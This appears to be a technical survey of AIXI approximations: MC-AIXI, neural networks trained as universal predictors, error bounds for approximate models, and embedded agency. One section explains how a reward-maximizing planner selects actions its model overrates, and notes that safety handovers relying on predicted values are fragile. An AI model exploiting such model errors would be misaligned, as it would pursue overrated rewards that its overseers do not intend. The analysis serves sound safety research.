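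The mixture contains every tree up to some maximum depth $D$. There are 5 tree shapes at depth 2, 458,330 at depth 5, and more than $10^{180}$ at depth 10. Veness and colleagues used depths from 32 to 96. As in AIXI, simpler models get more prior weight, and each extra bit needed to describe a tree's shape halves that weight. At depth 2, the tree that ignores the past has a prior weight of 1/2, and each of the other four has 1/8.

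No computer could update so many trees one by one. Context tree weighting, a method that Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens published in 1995, computes their exact weighted average without doing so. It stores one large tree with a node for every context, meaning every possible run of up to $D$ recent bits. Each node counts how often a 0 and a 1 have followed its context. After $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, the node's own estimate that the next bit is 1 is

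$$\frac{b+\frac12}{a+b+1}.$$

Multiplying these estimates as the bits arrive gives the probability that the node, on its own, assigns to all the bits it has seen. Call this $P_{\text{own}}$. The weighted probability of a node $n$ is then

$$P_w(n)=\tfrac12 P_{\text{own}}(n)+\tfrac12 P_w(n0)\,P_w(n1),$$

where $n0$ and $n1$ are the two nodes that look one bit further back. The first half covers trees that stop at this node, and the second half covers trees that continue. The two probabilities are multiplied because every bit that reaches $n$ goes on to exactly one of the two nodes below it. At the maximum depth, $P_w$ is just $P_{\text{own}}$.

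Suppose the maximum depth is 2 and the bits so far are 010101. The first two bits serve only as context, so four are left to count.

| Latest bits | Zeros that followed | Ones that followed | $P_{\text{own}}$ | $P_w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any | 2 | 2 | 3/128 | 21/256 |
| …1 | 2 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| …0 | 0 | 2 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| …01 | 2 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| …11 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| …10 | 0 | 2 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
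| …00 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The top row combines the two rows below it: ½ · 3/128 + ½ · 3/8 · 3/8 = 21/256. Adding the contributions of the five trees gives the same answer, since the tree that ignores the past contributes ½ · 3/128 and each of the other four contributes ⅛ · 9/64.

To predict the next bit, we add a 0 and recalculate. The top value becomes 33/512, so the probability of a 0 is 33/512 divided by 21/256, which is 11/14, or about 79 percent. The tree that ignores the past still gives a 0 a probability of 50 percent, but its share of the weight has fallen from 1/2 to 1/7.

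The new bit changes only three of the seven nodes, the ones on the path from the current two-bit context to the top. At depth 96, it changes 97 nodes. The work for each bit therefore grows in proportion to the depth $D$, while the number of trees grows roughly as $2^{2^D}$. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) applies the same method to text at a depth of 20 bits, which covers at most two and a half characters of plain English.

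To account for its own actions, MC-AIXI adds the bits of each action to the context but leaves them out of its counts, so it predicts percepts given actions without predicting the actions themselves. It also keeps a separate large tree for each bit of the percept, so that it doesn't mix reward bits with observation bits.

### Sampled futures

Expectimax examines every possible future. In tic-tac-toe, MC-AIXI has 9 actions and receives one of 19,683 observations, so looking nine steps ahead would mean considering about $10^{47}$ sequences. MC-AIXI samples a few hundred or a few thousand of them with Monte Carlo tree search, a method already successful in computer Go. Before each action, the agent repeats these steps until its time runs out:

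1. Starting from the real history, choose imagined actions and draw the percepts at random from the mixture, until the path leaves the part of the search tree built so far.
2. Add a new node there.
3. Continue with random actions up to the horizon and add up the rewards.
4. Use the total to update the average reward of every node along the path.

The choice of imagined actions in step 1 has to balance two aims. The search should spend most of its time on promising actions, but an action may look bad only because its first few samples were unlucky. At each node $h$, the search picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

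$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)}+C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}.$$

Here $\hat V(ha)$ is the average total reward in the samples that took $a$. Dividing it by the remaining horizon $m$ and the reward range $\beta - \alpha$ puts it on a common scale. $T(h)$ is the number of visits to the node, and $T(ha)$ is the number of those visits that took $a$. The second term is the exploration bonus, scaled by the constant $C$. The search always tries actions with no samples first.

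Suppose that left has a scaled average of 0.6 after 90 samples, right has 0.5 after 10, and $C$ is 0.5. The bonus is 0.11 for left and 0.34 for right, so the search tries right. If right still averages 0.5 after 40 samples, its bonus falls to 0.17 and the search returns to left. When time is up, the agent takes the real action with the best average.

The program also updates the context trees with the imagined percepts, as if they were real, so the search can account for the value of the information an action would bring. Afterwards, the program reverses these updates one by one, which is faster than saving a copy of the trees. With unlimited samples, the estimates converge to the full expectimax values.

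### Mazes, tigers and poker

Veness and colleagues tested MC-AIXI on small problems, most of them established benchmarks, without giving it the rules of any of them.

- In the one-dimensional maze, the agent moves left or right along four cells, gets 1 for reaching the third, and always sees the same thing.
- In the cheese maze, a mouse sees only which neighbouring cells are walls, and several places look alike.
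- In Tiger, one door hides gold worth 10 and the other a tiger that costs 100. Listening costs 1 and points to the right side 85 percent of the time. Extended Tiger adds a chair. The agent hears the tiger only while seated but has to stand up to open a door.
- In the 4×4 grid, the agent can't see where it is. It gets 1 for reaching the bottom right corner, and then starts again from a random cell.
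- In tic-tac-toe, the opponent moves at random, and an illegal move costs more than a loss.
- In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent plays rock again after winning with rock and otherwise chooses at random.
- Kuhn poker is a two-player game with three cards that still rewards bluffing. The opponent plays an equilibrium strategy, which limits the agent to an average of 1/18 per round.

The agent first learned while taking many random actions. The scores below come from the 5,000 steps it then played without random actions. The paper states the optimal score only for Kuhn poker, but the optimal scores for four other problems can be worked out from their rules.

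| Problem | Steps of experience | Samples per action | Seconds per action | Average reward | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | |
| 4×4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | |
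| Rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.056 |

In rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock, then play paper, which is certain to win. Scissors breaks even on average and loses to rock a third of the time, so one step in four is a certain win. In Tiger, the best strategy is to listen until the tiger has been heard two more times behind one door than the other, then open the door where it was heard less. The agent scored above the long-run optimum in Tiger by luck. Meeting two fewer tigers than expected in 5,000 steps would account for the difference.

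Veness and colleagues also report near-optimal play on the other three problems. MC-AIXI matched or beat two earlier general learning agents, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on every problem where the team could run them. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010), a conference paper, reports that their agent reached the optimum in rock-paper-scissors within a million steps, while Active-LZ was still below it after 100 million.

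These problems test learning more than planning. When Veness and colleagues replaced the tree search with a cruder planner, which tries each first action and then acts at random, the scores on six of the eight problems barely changed. Rock-paper-scissors fell from 0.25 to 0.20. Only Extended Tiger, which needs a sequence of different actions, got much worse, falling from 3.97 to −0.97.

The hardest test was a version of Pac-Man in which the agent doesn't see the whole maze. At each step it gets 16 bits, which encode whether there are walls next to it, whether ghosts or food are in its line of sight, whether it can smell food nearby, and whether a power pill is active. The game has about $10^{60}$ states, and nobody knows the optimal score. MC-AIXI learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, and it improved with more experience and with more search. It didn't learn to chase ghosts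 after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long empty corridors.

### A much smaller set of worlds

MC-AIXI takes little computation because the data on the two sides of a tree's branch don't overlap, so a single multiplication combines every tree on one side with every tree on the other. Programs don't split up this way. A faster computer could run MC-AIXI with deeper trees and more samples, but its mixture would still consist of trees rather than AIXI's programs.

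After seeing a few hundred digits of π, AIXI would come to favour a short program that computes them. MC-AIXI would go on giving 0 and 1 about even odds, because its suffix tree can only count what followed each recent run of bits, and in π each bit is followed by 0 and 1 about equally often.

Its memory is also short. A step of Pac-Man takes 26 bits for the action, observation and reward, so a depth of 96 bits covers less than four steps. The agent can't learn that a key it picked up at step 3 opens a door much later, unless its last few percepts still show that it has the key. A deep enough tree could represent any world with a limited lifetime, but it might need a separate leaf for nearly every history, and the agent would have to visit each leaf to learn anything about it. Veness and colleagues accept that their agent would need prohibitive amounts of experience in such cases, and think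 it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound.

Unlike AIXI, MC-AIXI also needs a separate rule for exploring. It looks only 2 to 12 steps ahead and would miss information that pays off later, so its designers made it act at random some of the time. In Pac-Man, more than a third of its actions were still random after 100,000 steps. Random actions are harmless in these games, which start again after every mistake, but not in a world with traps. The paper argues that the agent's average reward approaches the optimum in worlds where the agent can always recover and where a fixed number of recent steps determines what happens next, but it acknowledges that even this argument isn't completely rigorous.

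Suwandi describes a further risk for any agent that plans with an approximate model. A search for the highest reward tends to find situations where the model predicts too much reward, and the agent may never have tried them.

Veness and colleagues conclude that AIXI, as a definition of optimal behaviour, can guide the design of practical algorithms, and their experiments support that claim. Other descriptions are stronger. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls MC-AIXI "an efficient approximation of AIXI", and Hutter wrote in 2012 that AIXI can learn tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and Kuhn poker from scratch. The agent that learned these games used a mixture of suffix trees, a short horizon and some forced exploration, so its success is little evidence of how much computation it would take to approximate a mixture over all programs.

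### Later versions

Between 2012 and 2014, several papers extended the mixture to larger classes of models. Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng (2022), in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions*, then let each node of the tree check any yes-or-no statement about the history, such as whether the infection rate has passed some level, instead of one recent bit. Veness and colleagues had suggested this extension.

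The new agent had to control a simulated epidemic among 1,133 people by choosing whom to vaccinate or quarantine. It selected useful statements from a list of 1,489 and learned to end outbreaks early, but mostly did not find the optimal policy. In one experiment, it kept vaccinating people who were already fully protected, because the statements on its list weren't enough for it to detect that further doses did nothing. The paper describes finding a good practical approximation of AIXI as an open problem.

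In *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents*, Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter (2023) point out that every earlier approximation used a set of models fixed in advance, and that no amount of data can correct for a model missing from the set. Their agent accepts new models from a human operator while it runs, and shifts weight to those that predict rewards well. The set can therefore grow, but someone still has to think of the right models.

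*A Model-Free Universal AI* keeps the context trees but drops the planning. Its agent, AIQI-CTW, uses the trees to predict how much reward will follow each action and usually takes the one with the highest prediction. In rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4×4 grid, it outperformed MC-AIXI when both had the same limited computing time, partly because it could take many more steps in that time. MC-AIXI can reach the optimum on these problems, but it needs orders of magnitude more computation.

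## Neural networks as approximate universal predictors

MC-AIXI can calculate the exact average of its models because suffix trees split into smaller suffix trees, but relying on them limits it to worlds that suffix trees describe well. Neural networks can approximate a mixture without anyone listing the models or calculating the average. When a network is trained to predict sequences from many different sources, the predictions with the lowest loss are those of a Bayesian mixture over the sources. If the sources covered enough of the possible programs, a large network could approach Solomonoff's mixture, which is the predictive half of AIXI.

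### How training produces a mixture

Most designers train predictors to minimise log loss. A predictor that gave the next symbol a probability of $p$ loses $-\log_2 p$ bits. If a 1 follows some history with frequency $q$, the average loss after that history is

$$-q\log_2 p-(1-q)\log_2(1-p),$$

and this is lowest when $p=q$. A network with the lowest possible loss therefore predicts each symbol with the frequency at which it follows that history in the training data.

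Suppose half of the training sequences come from a fair lamp and half from a lamp that is always red. Of the sequences that begin with three reds, 8/9 come from the second lamp. Red therefore comes next in 8/9 + 1/9 · 1/2 = 17/18 of them, and the best network predicts red with probability 17/18. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, though nobody programmed it into the network. The network's parameters stay fixed after training, so it can adapt to a new lamp only because the lamp's history is part of its input.

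If training draws the source $\nu$ with probability $w(\nu)$, the predictor with the lowest average loss is the mixture $\xi=\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\nu$. The prior $w(\nu)$ is the share of the training data that comes from $\nu$.

### Training on random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) used programs as the sources of training data. One can sample from Solomonoff's prior by feeding random bits to a universal machine and recording its output. A network trained on enough of these samples would converge to the universal mixture if it could represent the mixture and training could find it. The paper calls both assumptions unrealistic.

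Grau-Moya and colleagues generated random programs in BrainPhoque, a language with seven instructions. They gave each program 200 memory cells and, because some programs run forever, stopped it after 1,000 steps or 256 printed symbols. Raising these limits brings the resulting prior closer to Solomonoff's. Most random programs print nothing interesting, but choosing the instructions with unequal probabilities produced 137 times as many interesting programs. They proved that the mixture stays universal under such a change.

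They trained five types of network in three sizes, each on 500,000 batches of 128 sequences. The networks were small by current standards. The largest of the Transformers, the type of network used in today's language models, had six layers.

The clearest result comes from separate networks trained on random suffix trees, because context tree weighting computes the exact Bayesian mixture for these sources. On sequences of 256 bits, the largest Transformer matched the exact mixture, and so did the largest LSTM, an older design that reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory. So a network can learn to predict like a Bayesian mixture from examples alone, at least for this restricted class of worlds.

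For random programs, nobody can compute the exact mixture. Grau-Moya and colleagues used the program that generated each sequence to calculate an upper limit on the mixture's loss. All the networks had a lower loss than this limit, without seeing the programs. The limit is loose because it is based on one program, and many others may print the same sequence. Transformers trained on program outputs also became slightly more accurate on 15 algorithmic tasks they had not trained on, such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

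Transformers did badly on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the length they had trained on. Solomonoff's predictor doesn't have this weakness, because once it has found the right program it can go on predicting forever. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they can't guarantee that their networks are universal in Solomonoff's sense. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites Tom Sterkenburg's stronger conclusion from 2018 that no computable approximation can have any of the optimality properties of Solomonoff's predictor.

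### The argument that scaling leads towards AIXI

In their report on what might follow human-level AI, Genewein and colleagues treat AIXI as a limit that real systems can approach from below. In their view, training a huge model to minimise log loss on internet text can count as a bounded form of universal compression that improves with scale. Prediction and compression are closely related because a predictor with a total log loss of 1,000 bits on some data can be used to encode that data in about 1,000 bits. Following AIXI's design would then mean adding explicit search and planning on top of the predictor.

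They add that the predictor could in principle handle most of the agent's task. They cite AIQI and Self-AIXI, neither of which searches through future plans. Self-AIXI also predicts its own behaviour.

The report concludes that these arguments offer some reasons why current methods could lead to superintelligence "without fundamental theoretical blockers", but the authors call the arguments neither complete nor conclusive. Current models still have trouble with continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning. The authors leave open how well today's agent software, or training with rewards, supplies the planning half of AIXI. They also acknowledge that AIXI theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

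They also warn against comparing AIXI, which starts with no data, with a language model already trained on much of the internet. The fair comparison is with an AIXI that has received the same data. Even then, a specialised system may do better on a particular set of tests, and AIXI is sure to win only once the range of tasks is broad enough.

### AIQI: predicting reward without modelling the world

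AIQI, the agent in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, predicts the return of each available action without using a model of the environment or planning. The return is the discounted total of the agent's rewards over the next $H$ steps. AIQI takes the action with the highest expected return, but with a small probability $\tau$ it acts at random instead.

AIQI's predictor is a Bayesian mixture of rules that map a history and an action to a distribution over returns. The agent learns each return only after a delay. With a horizon of $H=3$, the return for step 10 depends on the rewards at steps 10, 11 and 12, so the agent can't use it at step 11. AIQI therefore rotates among several predictors. With four of them, one handles steps 2, 6, 10, 14 and so on, and by step 14 the agent knows the return for step 10.

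The proof uses single changes of action to show that an agent without a plan will not miss a much better strategy, even one whose rewards come only after many steps. Suppose that at every step the agent could gain at most $\delta$ by changing one action and then behaving as before. Its value is then within $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ of the best possible, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. For $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.001$, this is 0.1. A much better long strategy must therefore contain some step that is already an improvement on its own. The agent needs the random actions so that its predictions also become accurate along paths it would not normally take.

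*A Model-Free Universal AI* proves that AIQI is strongly asymptotically optimal up to a chosen margin $\varepsilon$. AIQI also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best value in the mixture $\xi$, the quantity AIXI maximises. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the theorem's conditions allow one random action in 10,000, a horizon of 917 steps and a rotation of 1,307 predictors. The theorem does not bound how long the agent takes to learn, and asymptotic optimality does not protect it from traps.

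The proof also assumes that the true distribution of returns is in the predictor's hypothesis class. That distribution depends on how AIQI acts, and AIQI's actions depend on the predictor, so the class has to contain a description of the agent's own behaviour. The known solution uses reflective oracles, idealised devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that can query the same oracle.

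The paper proves that AIQI can fail when it learns from another agent's history, even where some policy would succeed. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI succeeds whenever any policy can. Suppose AIQI learns from the records of a driver who always turns back after entering the motorway. Entering the motorway has a low return in these records, so AIQI avoids it, although driving on would reach the destination. AIXI could learn the roads from the same records and plan a better route.

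### Do language models estimate Solomonoff's mixture?

In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) reject the idea that training on text amounts to universal induction. They point out that log loss rewards a model for matching whatever distribution it trains on. The loss doesn't enumerate programs or halve a program's weight for each extra bit of length. More computation brings the model closer to the training distribution but doesn't change the target. When Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on the outputs of random programs, the preference for short programs came from the data.

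Zenil and colleagues also consider compression a weak test of universal induction. A standard file compressor shortens text by finding repeated strings, which it can do well without finding the program that generated the data. In one of their experiments, context tree weighting predicted the next bit much better than a Transformer but was no better at identifying the mechanism that had produced the data.

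They tested 26 versions of language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, on digit sequences from a class of 177,591 programs, and compared them with a simple code that predicts each digit from how often it has appeared so far. A mixture that gives this code a weight of 0.1 never falls more than $\log_2 10$, or 3.32, bits behind it, because the mixture's probability for any sequence is at least a tenth of the code's. After 24 symbols, the best model was 4.5 bits behind the code, the median model 36.5 and the worst 128. Over 256 symbols, the gap for the best three levelled off at 7 to 13 bits, as it would for a mixture that gave the code a weight between 1/128 and 1/8,192, while other models kept falling further behind.

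These results are strong evidence that most of the tested models don't behave like a universal mixture on such sequences. They are weaker evidence about the largest models. Some of the tested versions were compressed to about two bits per parameter, and Zenil and colleagues set apart newer systems such as Fable and Astra, which they no longer regard as purely statistical language models.

Wan and Mei have argued that minimising a language model's loss approximates Solomonoff's prior. They combine a trained model with a decoder to make a program that prints a given text. A lower loss makes the program shorter, which gives the text more weight. Zenil and colleagues accept this construction but reply that it counts only one family of programs. Its total weight is a lower bound on Solomonoff's, and may rise while remaining far from the true value. Wan and Mei's later version assumes that the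 bound is already close to the true value.

The two camps agree on more than the title of Zenil's paper suggests. Zenil and colleagues accept that a network could learn a Solomonoff-like procedure, and Grau-Moya and colleagues never claimed that log loss alone would produce one. They still disagree about whether human text is varied enough for a network to learn one from it. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that human text has the advantage of reflecting the tasks people care about, which random programs rarely do.

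### Small average errors and rare worlds

A network that has learned roughly the right mixture will still make errors, and the type of error matters. *Prediction Under Imperfect Compression* (2026) studies predictors that search for the shortest description of the data but don't quite find it. Their total prediction error stays finite if the description is always within a fixed number of bits of the shortest, but this isn't guaranteed if it is only within a fixed percentage. For a million-bit description, a margin of one percent is 10,000 bits, which leaves room for a badly wrong model.

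Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, measure how far a trained network falls short of the exact mixture by $\eta$, the network's expected log loss on a whole sequence minus the mixture's. Averaged over the prior, the network's extra squared error is at most $\eta\ln2$, so a small $\eta$ means good average performance.

The error in a single world can be much larger than the average. A world with a prior weight of one in a million supplies one in a million training sequences. An extra loss of 1,000 bits in that world adds only 0.001 bits to the average, so training may leave it in place. In a world of prior weight $w$, the extra error can therefore be of order $\eta/w$. Under the universal prior, $w$ is about $2^{-K}$ for a world of complexity $K$, so the error can be of order $\eta\,2^K$.

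Li and Teng show how such an error can arise. For example, a world might always print the same sequence, with an opening that has a probability of only $2^{-20}$ under the mixture. Suppose the network is changed to give 0 and 1 equal probability for each of the 1,048 bits after this opening. Each change adds at most 1 bit to the network's loss when the opening occurs, so together they add at most 0.001 bits on average under the mixture. In the chosen world, the opening always occurs, and each change adds ½ to the squared error, for a total of 524. Li and Teng prove that infinitely many computable worlds allow errors of this order.

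An agent's choice of actions adds another way for a situation to be rare. Suwandi measures it with a coverage ratio $\kappa$, the largest factor by which the agent visits any combination of history and action more often than the training data did. If the right lever appears in 1 percent of training episodes and the agent always pulls it, $\kappa$ is 100. For a world with prior weight $2^{-K}$, Suwandi's bound on the total squared error is

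$$\ln2\,\Big(\sqrt{K}+\sqrt{\kappa\,\eta\,2^{K}}\Big)^2.$$

For $K=20$, $\kappa=1$ and $\eta=0.001$ bits, the exact mixture's error is at most $20\ln 2$, or about 14. The square roots in the formula are about 4.5 and 32.4, so the approximation's error is at most about 941. Suwandi adds the errors for both possible bits, so these totals are twice those in the earlier bound for Solomonoff's predictor. The next table uses the same $\eta$ for other worlds.

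| Complexity $K$ | Exact mixture | Approximation, $\kappa=1$ | Approximation, $\kappa=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 7 | 12 | 120 |
| 20 bits | 14 | 941 | 75,000 |
| 30 bits | 21 | 750,000 | 75 million |

The squared error can't exceed 2 per step, so a bound of 941 is informative only for episodes of more than 470 steps. In shorter episodes, the approximation could be wrong at every step without violating the bound. An $\eta$ of 0.001 is also very hard to achieve, because $\eta$ accumulates over the whole episode. A network with an excess loss of 0.01 bits per step would have an $\eta$ of 10 after 1,000 steps, and the bound for $K=20$ would then be in the millions.

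Suwandi proves that the order $\kappa\,\eta\,2^K$ is unavoidable in general, and that computable predictors can have errors of this size. These are worst-case results, and they don't show that trained networks make such errors.

The two kinds of rarity multiply only once the history has revealed the rare world. If the agent has seen nothing that distinguishes its world from the others, the network makes the same predictions in all of them, and the factor $2^K$ disappears. Suppose one world in a million shows a special signal after an action that training data contain in one episode out of 100. Only one episode in 100 million then includes both the action and the signal, so a network trained on ten million episodes has probably never had to predict what follows the signal.

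Changing the reference machine can also degrade an approximate predictor much more than an exact one. If program lengths on the two machines differ by at most $c$ bits, Li and Teng find that $\eta$ may be multiplied by up to $4^c$ when they average over the new machine's prior. For $c=7$, that is a factor of 16,384.

### Why planners find their model's mistakes

Any agent that searches for the highest predicted reward, as MC-AIXI does, tends to choose actions that its model overrates and avoid those that it underrates. This happens even if the model is as likely to underestimate a reward as to overestimate it.

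Suwandi gives an extreme example. An agent pulls one of two levers 20 times and then gets a reward of 0 or 1. Pulling left 20 times has a one-quarter chance of earning a reward of 1, and every other sequence has a one-half chance. The model predicts the correct chance for every sequence except the 20 left pulls, for which it predicts three quarters. If the pulls in the training data are random, that sequence appears about once in a million episodes, and $\eta$ is less than a millionth of a bit. A planner that searches all the sequences will pick the 20 left pulls because the model predicts an average reward of 0.75. The actual average is 0.25, while any other sequence would have given 0.5.

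Underestimates can also persist. Suppose a safe action is rewarded 50 percent of the time and another is rewarded 90 percent of the time, but the model predicts 10 percent for the second. If the training data contain only the safe action, $\eta$ is exactly 0. The planner never tries the better action, so, like the dogmatic agent at the levers, it gets no evidence against its mistake.

Suwandi also shows that, on a scale where the best possible return is 1, a planner with an approximate model loses on average at most $\sqrt{2\ln2\cdot\kappa\,\eta}$ compared with one that uses the exact mixture, if neither planner's coverage ratio exceeds $\kappa$. With $\eta=0.001$, the bound is about 0.04 for $\kappa=1$ and 0.37 for $\kappa=100$. Once $\kappa$ reaches 722, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. The square root can't be improved in general, because a tiny error can change the decision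 when two actions are almost equally good.

This average is taken over worlds, so it can hide a complete failure in one of them. Suppose that only the left lever gives a reward in world A, only the right one does in world B, and the two worlds are equally likely. An exact planner that breaks ties to the left gets the full reward in A. An approximate planner with even the slightest error in favour of the right lever chooses right and gets nothing in A, but its average over both worlds is the same. Safety mechanisms that depend on predicted values, such as the handover to a mentor in Golden Handcuffs, can also be sensitive to small errors. If the worst imagined reward is −1,000, an error of 0.001 in its probability shifts the expected value by about 1.

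Better training data can reduce both penalties. If developers devote 1 percent of training to an important family of rare worlds, Li and Teng's bound on the extra error, averaged over that family, is about 6 for $\eta=0.001$, however rare those worlds were before. If the training data lack certain actions, adding more worlds doesn't help, and someone has to collect episodes in which an agent takes those actions.

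### Checking a deployed model

Suwandi points out that none of the arguments comparing language models with Solomonoff's predictor show that a particular model has a small $\eta$. To apply the theorems to a deployed agent, a developer would have to show several things.

- The model's excess loss is small. This requires knowing the loss of the exact mixture on new episodes from the training distribution. A low training loss isn't enough, and neither is a good score on unrelated text.
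- Training covered the agent's choices. The developer needs coverage ratios for complete histories, both for the policy that the planner selects and for the best alternative. Having seen similar-looking situations doesn't count.
- The recorded history contains everything that influenced the actions in the training data. A human demonstrator who could see something that the record leaves out would violate this condition.
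- The model's memory is long enough. If it discards early parts of the history that matter later, $\eta$ can't fall below a certain level, however much it trains.
- The planner comes close to maximising the predicted return, and this return is the one that the developer cares about.

The excess loss is the hardest to establish. Finding a better predictor for the same episodes shows that $\eta$ is at least the difference between the two losses. Failing to find one doesn't show that $\eta$ is small, and no program can compute the loss of Solomonoff's mixture exactly. A network trained on finite data may also give probability zero to something absent from its training data, which makes $\eta$ infinite if that thing can happen. Li and Teng avoid this by measuring squared error instead, but their guarantee includes constants that depend on the unknown source and the length of the sequences.

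All the conditions can be checked in small artificial settings. Suwandi proposes using a finite set of environments with a fixed horizon and exact fractions for all probabilities. A computer can calculate the mixture, the coverage ratios and the best policy, and compare a trained network with them. Grau-Moya and colleagues ran this kind of test with suffix trees, but only for prediction. A similar test with actions would show how close trained agents come to the worst cases, but it could not certify an agent for a world outside the set.

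## An agent that is part of its world

A trained network runs on a computer that is part of the world the network predicts. AIXI theory leaves this out because its agents exchange only actions and percepts with their environment. An embedded agent is a physical part of the world it acts in, so heat, radiation or a falling object can affect the machinery that does its thinking.

### Alexei and Emmy

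AIXI's formula sums over possible percepts but takes a maximum over the agent's later actions. AIXI therefore considers many ways the world might respond, but assumes that the same perfect calculation will choose all its later actions. A program in the mixture can break the robot's wheels, black out its camera or stop all rewards, but no program can make AIXI worse at choosing actions.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain the difference with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. His mind is large enough to hold every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself, because nothing in the game can alter his brain. Emmy lives in the real world. She has no controller, is smaller than her world, and is made of the same material as everything around her. She can also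 change herself, for better or worse. AIXI is a good theory of how Alexei works, and Demski and Garrabrant want an equally good one for Emmy.

Even choosing is harder to define for Emmy, because her choice is one more fact about her world that she may be able to work out in advance. Demski and Garrabrant show how this can go wrong with a program that can take either $5 or $10. The program knows its own code and searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. It takes the $5 if it proves that the $5 is better, and otherwise takes the $10.

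If the program found a proof of the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing", it would take the $5. The first half of the statement would then be true, and so would the second, because logic counts an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true. By Löb's theorem, any statement for which this can be proved is itself provable, so if the program searches for long enough, it finds the proof and takes the $5.

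### Too small to hold the world

Suppose a world consists of 13 bits, and 10 of them make up the agent. The agent has 1,024 possible states and the world has 8,192, so each agent state has to represent eight world states on average. A bigger agent has the same problem, because the world contains the agent and always has more bits. A complete model of the world would also have to include a complete model of the agent, which would fill the agent's memory by itself.

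This argument rules out a full copy of the world's state, but not a short description of it. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, a small agent might know the true physics and the starting state but be able to work out their consequences only very roughly. It would have the first two abilities of Laplace's demon without the unlimited calculation. That isn't enough to apply Bayes' rule, which requires the probability each hypothesis assigned to the latest percept.

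Limiting the hypotheses to manageable programs doesn't solve the problem. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, describes a predictor that considers only programs below a certain length that take at most $t$ steps between percepts. If $t$ is a million and the predictor runs 1,000 such programs for all million steps, it needs a billion steps per percept. Any program that simulates a world containing the predictor must take at least that many, which exceeds the limit of a million. The predictor therefore gives zero probability to any world that contains it.

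Soares names AIXItl as an example, but AIXItl limits the candidate agents, not the environments. The argument applies instead to the smaller mixture of environments that Hutter considered as an alternative. Even there, a faster program might happen to output the same percepts as the real world, so the predictor could still predict well with a false model of the world it is in.

In general, though, an embedded agent can't assume that the true environment is in its hypothesis class (realizability). For exact AIXI, this assumption fails for a different reason. A world that contained AIXI would have to compute AIXI's choices, which no program can do, so that world isn't in AIXI's mixture.

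Without realizability, an agent's beliefs may never settle. Suppose a lamp lights red or blue with equal probability each time, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, that it lights red three quarters of the time or one quarter of the time. The agent starts by giving them equal weight. Each red light triples the odds in favour of the first hypothesis, and each blue light divides them by three. When reds lead by five, the agent gives odds of 243 to 1 that the lamp favours red, and when blues lead by five, it gives the same odds that the lamp favours blue. Both will happen infinitely often, so the agent never stops changing its mind.

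The agent's total log loss is still guaranteed to be at most 1 bit above that of the better hypothesis, because each began with half of the weight. But both hypotheses lose about 0.2 bits more per light than a correct hypothesis would. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the agent's stated probabilities may also not match actual frequencies, its estimates of averages may be arbitrarily bad, and it may misidentify causes. They add that even in an uncomputable world, AIXI's loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a bounded amount, but the known optimality results for its actions all require realizability.

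### An anvil, a hot computer and a radioactive room

The best-known example of an embedded agent in danger is an anvil hanging over the computer that runs it. AIXI can give weight to programs that stop printing percepts, or give no more rewards, once the anvil falls. It may avoid the anvil for that reason, and a designer could help by adding a low reward for damage, which would work like pain in animals. But AIXI can't represent the anvil destroying the calculation that chooses its actions, because its formula assumes that it will go on choosing the best action at every later step. Its model therefore leaves out the most important reason to avoid the anvil, though this doesn't prove that AIXI would drop the anvil on itself.

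In Soares's "Heating Up" game, the agent faces a box of ten prizes. One action, P, takes a single prize for a reward of 1. Another, X, opens the box for a reward of 10, but the agent must first reverse a hash, which takes an enormous amount of computation. The box contains a thermometer and destroys all the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat.

In AIXI's framework, an environment's percepts can depend only on the history and the latest action, so no environment can describe this game. Suppose two agents with the same history both choose P, one immediately and the other after a long attempt to reverse the hash. The box gives the first agent 1 and the second nothing, although both took the same action. Soares concludes that the Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence can't test an agent on games like this.

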